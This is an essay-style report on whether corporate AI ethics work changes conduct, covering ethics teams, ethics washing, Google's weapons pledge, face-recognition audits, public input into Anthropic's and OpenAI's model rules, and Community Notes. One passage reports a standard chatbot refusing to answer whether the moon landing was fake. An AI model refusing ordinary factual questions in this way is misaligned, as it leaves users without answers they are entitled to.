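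Before the team published its results, users had found the problem and Twitter had promised to change the cropping, so the team deserves only part of the credit. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, nearly the whole team lost their jobs. The automatic crop does not seem to have come back. Twitter had solved the problem by removing the software, so nobody had to keep checking it. The team had also studied whether the timeline amplified some political parties more than others. That study needs repeating whenever the algorithm changes, but the company seems to have published no follow-up.

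Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. There is too little public evidence to say which of the teams' changes survived. One fairness measure, however, was legally binding regardless of how Meta reorganised its staff. In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts, so that the mix of sex and estimated race among the people who see an advert resembles the mix among those eligible to see it. An outside reviewer checked the results against numerical targets, and a court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

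### Which powers mattered?

Control over what gets released seems to have mattered most. Apple's app reviewers had it, and the engineer on the hospital software briefly had something similar because management needed him. Most ethics staff have nothing like it. Rakova and colleagues recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a project, and Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted authority to require changes before a launch. None of the ethics teams and boards described here had a veto that the chief executive could not override.

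Access to executives helps, but Axon's experience shows that it is unreliable. The board dealt with the same chief executive, Smith, in 2019 and 2022 and got opposite results. Axon could postpone face recognition, which Smith thought had technical flaws. The armed drone was Smith's personal project, which he had described in a 2019 book and believed would save lives. An adviser with good access can tell an executive something new, but is in a weak position when the executive has already heard the objection and disagrees.

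Without a budget, ethics work falls to volunteers, and nobody can afford to collect better data when a model turns out to be biased. But a company can fund this work and still not act on the findings. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. Twitter's ethics team had enough staff to publish serious research, but the company still eliminated it in a single round of layoffs.

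Legal duties are the hardest of these powers for a company to withdraw. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often use existing or expected regulation to get money and attention for their work. The housing settlement was stronger than most laws because it set targets and had someone outside Meta check whether the company met them. A vaguer duty could just produce more of the paperwork Waldman found in privacy offices.

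Publicity substituted for formal power at both Axon and Twitter, but only after the public had something to be angry about. This also biases the evidence, because reporters hear about quarrels but outsiders can find no trace of a product that a company quietly refuses to build. Microsoft's refusal to the Californian police is publicly known because the company's president mentioned it at a conference. If Microsoft had turned down even one in 20 of its 900 sensitive cases, it would have refused 45 projects, far more than anyone outside has heard of. Microsoft could settle the matter by publishing a yearly count of the projects it refused, restricted and approved, and having an independent auditor compare a sample of the original proposals with what customers received.

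## How can ethics washing be told apart from real change?

Companies seldom publish the projects they refuse, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by the ethics work they choose to show. Critics call this work ethics washing when a company uses it to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts ethics as a reputational asset with ethics as a binding constraint. A commitment can be a bit of both. Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons probably cost it some business, but executives dropped the pledge in 2025.

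### The charge

The argument has four premises: a company does visible ethics work, such as publishing principles or setting up an advisory board; the work demands little of it; politicians and the public then see less need for a law; and the company behaves as it would have anyway. If all four are true, the ethics work has left people worse off, because they might otherwise have had the law.

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". Wagner described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been involved in a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for it. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for basing voluntary ethics guidelines on rights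 that EU law already protected.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of the 52 experts who wrote those guidelines. In a 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He complained partly that the longer companies keep a debate going, the longer they can operate without a law. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry members got the term deleted. Half the group came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four members were experts in ethics. Even so, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

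Green (2021) describes ethics washing as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation "without committing to ethical behavior". He stresses that many of the reforms require little of companies and that ethics boards usually have no veto. Ethics washing in this sense doesn't require anyone to lie, since an ethics team can be sincere and still be useful to its employer mainly as publicity.

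### How well do the premises hold up?

The first premise is easy to confirm. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, in which two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. The second premise usually holds for a published statement, which takes little more than staff time to produce. It holds less well for a rule that turns customers away, such as Microsoft's restrictions on its synthetic voice product.

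The EU is a good test of the premise about regulation, because Metzinger's group wrote its guidelines there and a law followed. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended talks on legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. That looks like the delay Metzinger described. But the group delivered its recommendations on legislation in June 2019, as the Commission had asked, including a ban on mass scoring of citizens.

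The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. Metzinger's red lines had covered research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face, and AI that hides what it is. The Act bans some forms of social scoring and restricts live face recognition by police, with exceptions. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Commission has published draft guidelines on this duty, according to heise online's *AI Transparency*. The Act does not cover military systems. Binding law therefore covers three of the four subjects in some form, and the Act's preamble cites the ethics guidelines.

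A law might have come sooner without the guidelines. If they did delay it, they probably did so in the two years before it was proposed, since the Act then passed in about three years, compared with four for the GDPR. Policymakers in Brussels have recently begun to shift their attention from regulation to competitiveness, which *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) attributes to complex, overlapping digital laws, not to companies' ethics work. In the United States, Congress had failed for decades to pass a general privacy law before any company published AI principles, so it evidently did not need them as an excuse for inaction.

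One has to check case by case whether a company's conduct stayed the same. Twitter removed its automatic photo crop, for example, while Axon returned to face recognition after its ethics board had gone. An ethics programme can also fail without being ethics washing, if it wastes the company's money without changing a product or winning anyone's trust.

### Two replies to the critics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, worries that accusations of ethics washing can turn into a dismissal of ethics itself. Some critics treat moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or an ivory-tower pastime. Others say that society needs law instead of ethics, even though deciding what the law should forbid is partly a moral question.

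Bietti's example is surveillance, where two people can both call for "regulation" and mean different laws. Someone who objects to surveillance because it leads to discrimination may be satisfied with rules that reduce the discrimination. Someone who thinks covert monitoring is disrespectful in itself will want a ban, however fair the system is.

Bietti defends moral reasoning but is critical of how companies use it. In a later version of the article, part of the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong", mainly because work that a company commissions and pays for will primarily benefit the company. Even a body that does its job can divert attention. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, rules on whether the company should remove particular posts, while Facebook remains free to adjust the algorithm that decides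 which posts people see.

The other reply is that a public promise gives staff and critics something to enforce. An engineer who objects to a project is harder to ignore if she can say it breaks the company's published rules. American regulators can also treat a broken promise to consumers as deception, although they have done this mostly over privacy and security. The reply is plausible, but it holds only if the promise is specific and the company can't simply rewrite it.

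### Four questions about a commitment

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. They include early and regular involvement of the people affected, independent oversight, an explanation of decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. Meeting these criteria would improve most corporate programmes, but they mainly concern procedure, so a company could meet all six and still release the same products. Four further questions are more useful for judging what the company does.

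One sign of real change is that a commitment rules out something profitable. A company that makes a running app would lose nothing by promising never to sell its maps to burglars, but a promise never to sell them to advertisers might cost it a good deal.

One test is whether outsiders can check what a company claims. For example, they can open a new account to see whether its maps are private by default, but they can't show that it has broken a promise to "respect privacy".

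One way to tell ethics washing from real change is by who can revoke the commitment. An executive can withdraw most voluntary promises simply by announcing it, but Meta could not do that with its housing settlement because a court could enforce it.

One test is whether the company kept its promise when doing so conflicted with its other interests. A promise that has never required the company to give anything up is untested, though not necessarily false. Withdrawing a promise isn't always a betrayal, because facts change. A company deserves credit if it announced the change plainly and replaced the promise with something equally strict.

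### Google's principles

Google wrote its AI principles after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to develop software that analysed drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google told staff at the start of June that it would not renew the contract, and published the principles on 7 June. The petition therefore explains Google's decision not to renew the contract better than the principles do.

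Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It said it would not build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms", but would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The wording was loose enough that competent lawyers could disagree about whether software that finds vehicles in drone footage has injury as its main purpose.

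Google's principles did rule out some profitable work. Maven alone might have led to billions of dollars in defence contracts, according to Green. In October 2018 Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might have lost or withdrawn anyway. That December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose face recognition, which Amazon was already selling. Reuters later reported that in 2020 Google had turned down a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate by race or sex. The lending case is the most persuasive evidence of real change among the three, since no petition seems to have forced the decision.

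Outsiders could check very little of this. Google published annual reports on its AI work but no full list of the projects it had refused. In 2021 it began to pursue large Pentagon contracts again, which Green counts against it. The principles had always allowed military work, so this was not necessarily a breach. The same year Google won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. To decide whether this broke the pledge, an outsider would need to know how the customers used the tools.

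On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers that was supposed to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, which Google could have overruled, and as Bietti points out, a more diverse membership would not have fixed that weakness. But the council is a poor example of successful ethics washing, since it brought Google nine days of bad publicity and very little trust.

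Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in developing it. Someone could sincerely change their mind for these reasons, but the post did not mention that the pledge was gone. Google instead promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks, a test that hardly any project would clearly fail if Google does the weighing.

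In April 2026, Google announced a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the contract permits any lawful government purpose but states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google's 2018 pledge had ruled out weapons whether or not a human controlled them. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles.

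About 600 employees had reportedly opposed the deal, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had spent months urging stricter terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". Google (2026) says in its annual report that it updated them in 2025.

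The opposition was smaller than in 2018, although the company was much larger. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned in October, told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation, which Google says its policies forbid. The US government also had other suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), a 1 May announcement named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. Refusing would therefore have cost Google money without keeping AI out of the military, though it would have kept Google's staff from working on military AI.

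Google's 2018 weapons pledge lasted almost seven years. It seems to have influenced some decisions while employees were watching closely, so calling it a sham from the beginning goes too far. But only Google could enforce it, and Google withdrew it 14 months before signing the kind of contract that would have tested it most. Critics could still cite the pledge as a standard in 2026, but it gave them no way to stop the deal.

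### An audit that companies did not control

Outside pressure can also start with a measurement. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classified people in photographs as men or women. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone.

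The products were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, which hid large differences between groups. IBM's software misclassified 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent each company its results before publication, giving it time to respond.

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

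| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's 2018 error rate for the same group was close to IBM's and Megvii's a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, Amazon and Kairos should have had lower error rates. Few methods in this field have evidence this good, because the same outsiders measured the same fault before and after the audit and could compare the results with those of companies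 the first audit had not covered.

The comparison is still incomplete because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. With only five companies, one unusual product can also change the result. IBM said it had already been working on a more accurate version for nine months when the audit came out. If so, some of its improvement would have happened without the audit. The audit may have made that work more urgent, or helped IBM choose which faces to add to its training data.

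Using the same photographs twice makes the results comparable, but a company could have tuned its software to do well on pictures of politicians. IBM's case shows why outsiders should do the checking. Its own test, on a similar set of photographs, had found a new error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. The two tests used different photographs and settings, so the gap does not prove that IBM was dishonest.

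The measure is also narrow. An algorithm that gets better at guessing someone's sex from a well-lit portrait won't necessarily get better at picking a suspect out of a crowd. Amazon pointed out that these are different tasks when it disputed the results. In December 2019, the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

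Fixing the errors did not require any of the companies to give up revenue. A product that works on more faces is easier to sell, so the audit did not show what they would do if fairness cost them money. Greater accuracy can even increase harm if police use the software to watch Black neighbourhoods. Bietti similarly argues that it matters both whether an algorithm recognises Black faces properly and whether anyone uses it where it can hurt Black people.

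Companies did later restrict who could use the technology. Over four days in June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. *Technology Ethics in Action* includes Bietti's view that activism led to such retreats. The timing suggests that the immediate cause was the protests over the police killing of George Floyd two weeks earlier, though campaigners had been citing the audits for two years. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft probably gave up less business, since it said it was not already selling the technology to American police departments.

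## Has public participation changed AI systems in use?

Public participation is meant to let the people an AI system affects help decide how it behaves, at an earlier stage than outside audits, which judge products already released. So far it has added one principle to the rules behind Anthropic's Claude models and led OpenAI to clarify at least one passage in its own rules. In both cases the company chose which suggestions to accept. Users have more direct power over Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches corrections to misleading posts, because their ratings determine which notes appear.

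### Comment or decision?

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and draws on interviews with 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface, for example the explanations shown with a system's output. Only eight let them help set the system's scope and purpose, and only eight took their advice on the model, for example on how certain it should be before it flags a case. None let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution.

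In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part. Most projects asked for people's preferences or values, typically in a single session. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing, which may be true if the two hours change something. The sample is limited to published research, so it can't show how often commercial products involve the public, and it leaves out teams that consulted nobody.

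The best evidence on commercial AI laboratories comes from *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed nine people who worked at such companies and three outside experts. They concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The researchers also found that participation cost a lot, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that companies saw little reason to publish what they had learned.

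Many interviewees already had an interest in participation, yet most could more easily describe methods they had heard of than methods their company had used. This suggests that companies rarely used these methods, though employees may also have been reluctant to discuss confidential projects. Several also said that participation is harder with general-purpose models. Members of the public can more easily say what they want from a tool for allocating school places than from a model that might write poems, diagnose rashes and screen job applicants. The interviews took place before Anthropic and OpenAI ran the public exercises described below.

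### Models that vote on food deliveries

WeBuildAI gave participants an unusual amount of influence by letting a model of each person's priorities vote on every decision. A team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that can use it. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation. Delivering to a nearby food pantry saves the volunteer time, but one across town may serve poorer people or have waited longer for a delivery.

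Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and date of last donation, and chose which should get the food. Software learned a scoring rule from these answers. Participants could also write a rule themselves and keep whichever version represented them better.

For a new donation, each model ranks the possible recipients and the system converts the ranks into points. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place earns one and third place earns none. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a nearby church first, a school second and a distant shelter third. A recipient organisation's model ranks the shelter first, then the school, then the church, and a staff member's model ranks the shelter first, then the church, then the school. The shelter gets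 four points, the church three and the school two, so the system recommends the shelter. The real system also weighted some groups more heavily than others, and participants wanted the charity's staff to have the most weight.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers reported that involving them made food distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. But they tested fairness by running the algorithm on past donations, which can't show whether volunteers would agree to the trips it recommended. The team designed a screen to help staff use the recommendations, but no published account seems to show that the charity adopted the system for its daily deliveries or kept it, so on the public evidence it is a promising prototype.

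### How Anthropic turned public votes into a model

Anthropic trains its Claude chatbot models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for how they should behave, which its staff had put together. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, replaced this constitution with principles from the public in an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

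The Collective Constitutional AI project recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the survey company did not track it. The project also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

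Participants voted on short statements in Polis, an online tool for finding where large groups agree. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they could not train a model to do, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements was that the AI should report illegal activity.

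Next, software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. For example, a statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72. They then worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which set the cut-off at 0.723.

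*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' levels of support partly answers this objection. If everyone in the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group supported a statement, about 86 per cent of all participants would be in favour, but its score would be only 0.60 and it would fail. However, the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. For instance, wheelchair users may vote like their neighbours on most things, in which case the software would not group them separately and they could not block a statement that harmed them.

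The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model used these instructions to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices steered the new model towards the preferred behaviour. The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's standard constitution, so any difference between the two should come from the principles.

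### What the public's principles changed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement on disability was comparatively large.

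Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They saw a small difference in how harmful the responses were, equivalent to one model winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and her colleagues label this scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model the raters found less harmful.

The public model was more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers less well than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and her colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A model can follow the public's rules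 without its answers matching the public's opinions, and here people seem to have wanted a chatbot that kept out of politics.

The experiment isolates the effect of the constitution unusually well but the effect of participation less well, because an Anthropic employee could have written a principle about disability without consulting anyone. A fairer test would add a third model, trained on a version of the standard constitution that a few experts had improved with the same time and budget. The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes this as a question nobody had yet investigated.

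In *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from the public process to the constitution for its new commercial models. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic said that adding it had reduced stereotyping. Most of the other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the public process.

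This effect is better documented than most in the literature on value-centered design. Anthropic's earlier constitution had no specific focus on accessibility, the public asked for one, and the company named the public process as the reason for the change. Anthropic might eventually have added something similar, but nothing suggests that it was about to. Still, the change is a single principle that few people would oppose. Anthropic has not published a reason for leaving out each of the public's other proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought they were unnecessary, impractical or wrong.

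### What OpenAI asked and what it accepted

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each saw five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four possible responses to each.

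OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

Some of the 80 per cent agreement may come from the AI model that did the ranking rather than from the rules in the Model Spec. The document leaves a lot open, so the model had to interpret it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. The figure therefore does not mean that people approved of 80 per cent of the Model Spec.

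OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed points the automatic method missed, such as a wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans.

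OpenAI accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the work, gives the wording of one accepted change. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording explicitly allows content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. This clarifies an existing rule, but users might not notice any difference.

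OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this could enable political targeting on a huge scale. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it hoped to allow this, but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account of both decisions.

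OpenAI's refusal over political messages may well have been right. Someone who ranks four responses to one request can't see what would happen if a million people made the same request the week before an election, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution. But it could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again. It also didn't show them its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in the new wording. The survey plausibly led to the political clarification, though OpenAI revises the Model Spec regularly and might have fixed an ambiguous sentence anyway.

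### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI next released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a research tool containing about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 requests. Participants in the 2025 study had rated or written the criteria. In one request, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The highest-rated criteria for that request included warning him about the legal penalties and challenging his stereotypes.

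The team then asked 982 people, some of them new to the study, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The criteria therefore capture part of what people want. But Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and that a higher score is not always better. They offer the criteria as a way to understand disagreement and examine models' behaviour, so the criteria do not bind the company. OpenAI says in its account of its approach to the Model Spec that it is also investing in public feedback of this kind.

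In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers and lists "several Claude models" among its authors, but the text did not come from a public vote. Because it describes Claude's values and character at length instead of listing short principles, the influence of any one suggestion from the public is harder to trace. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had consulted people from different fields and traditions while writing the constitution, and was now talking to religious, philosophical and cultural communities about how an AI model should develop good character.

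Anthropic's later surveys were much larger than its 2023 exercise. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and 64 per cent said they feared that it would cause job losses. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company had an AI system interview Claude users in 159 countries. These surveys asked mainly about hopes, worries and experiences, whereas participants in 2023 proposed rules and voted on them. A company can learn from people's fear of losing their jobs, but it can't write that fear into a constitution as it could a proposed rule about disability.

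Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses findings from such research to change Claude's behaviour. It does not seem to have published an example of a rule that changed because of either survey. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), it asked the public for questions about AI and promised to report the specific actions it takes in response. If those reports link each action to the question that prompted it, outsiders can judge the effect much better than they can now.

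### Community Notes: when ratings decide

Twitter began testing Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful. The software uses past ratings, rather than questions about politics, to identify who usually disagrees.

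The model treats each rating as the sum of three parts: a baseline, the note's general helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant. Suppose the baseline is 0.25 and 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and the other twenty −1.

| | Helpful to the 80 | Helpful to the 20 | Helpful overall | Slant | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
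| Note A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.45 |

For note A, the larger group's average rating of 1.0 is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40, and the smaller group's average of 0.2 is 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.40. A note normally needs a general helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear, so X would show note B rather than the more popular note A. The real calculation follows the same principle, but it estimates everyone's viewpoint at the same time and applies further checks.

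Notes reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not, and estimated that notes reduced reposts by 46 per cent after they appeared, but by only 12 per cent over the whole life of the post. If both estimates are right, about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note had already happened when the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear sign that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts across the platform.

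The agreement rule explains some of the delay, because a note has to wait for ratings from people with different viewpoints. It also keeps most notes hidden, and a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, found that 209 of the 283 misleading posts it examined about the 2024 American election did not display an accurate note that volunteers had written. The notes that do appear seem fairly reliable, at least on Covid-19 vaccines, where medical researchers checked 205 notes and judged 97.5 per cent to be entirely accurate.

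The public's influence is much easier to trace in a note displayed on X than in a sentence in the Model Spec, because X publishes the code and the ratings. An outsider can repeat the calculation and see that the note would not have appeared without those ratings. But users did not write the agreement rule, and X can change it or close the system. Meta adopted a similar system in 2025, starting with X's published code, but ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Whether Meta's users are better off depends on how the notes compare with the fact-checkers they replaced.

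Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily copy this arrangement. A bad note does limited damage because it concerns one post, but a rule in a constitution affects millions of conversations, and the people who vote for it can't see most of its effects. A company could still let the public decide a limited set of questions, such as how a chatbot should handle requests for political opinions, and commit in advance to accepting the result.

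### Are a thousand people enough?

A thousand well-chosen people are enough for a simple national poll to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points, although critics of these exercises often object that a thousand is a tiny fraction of the public. The estimates here are less precise because participants were spread across many questions or countries. Anthropic's 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. OpenAI's participants outside the United States averaged about 37 per country, and each request in the published data had about 17 raters, which gives a margin of about 24 points. A narrow majority on a single request is therefore very weak evidence of public opinion.

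Both companies acknowledge that their samples were small and did not represent the world's population. OpenAI calls its study a first step and says it wants to include more people. Huang and colleagues also suggest letting participants discuss the statements before they vote and showing them how a model would behave under each rule. Discussion might help more than adding participants, since people can agree that a chatbot should be "helpful" but mean different things by it.

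The objection that companies choose the questions is harder to answer. OpenAI chose every request that its participants saw, and it acknowledges that this shaped their feedback. Anthropic's participants could add their own statements. Its researchers argue that the 21 starting statements, out of 275 in total, probably made little difference. Both companies released their data, so critics can look for views that the companies ignored.

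Neither exercise covered the company's own conduct. Participants could vote on how Claude should talk about politics, but not on whether Anthropic should release a more powerful model or who should be able to buy it. The printers who helped design UTOPIA's newspaper software had faced the same limit. Huang and her colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover decisions about the organisation, and worry that it could distract people from them.

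## What does this record predict for alignment work inside AI companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the public comment on how their models should talk, but they alone decide what to train and when to release it. Alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and in keeping with human values, depends heavily on those decisions. The history of value-centered design suggests that alignment work will reach users when it also improves the product, but that companies will often set it aside when it would delay a release. Events since 2023 mostly fit this pattern, although in 2026 both companies held models back for safety reasons more often than that history would suggest.

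### Four predictions

Companies will ship value work that also improves the product. Google's clearer Suggest Edit button helped women find the feature and helped men too, and software that makes fewer mistakes on darker-skinned faces is easier to sell. This prediction would be wrong for alignment if companies didn't use cheap, popular safety improvements, or if they shipped unpopular ones just as readily.

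Companies will set aside alignment work that delays a release unless someone with the power to stop the launch supports it. When ethics staff objected in the past, product managers usually controlled the time and money. Axon's chief executive announced an armed drone soon after his ethics board had voted against a trial. Several costly delays that began with advice from staff who had no veto would count against this prediction, provided that no regulator, reporter or rival was also pushing the company to delay.

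AI companies will weaken or drop promises that outsiders can't check or enforce, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons after almost seven years. A company could disprove this by keeping a precise and expensive promise for several years, including after a competitor dropped the same one.

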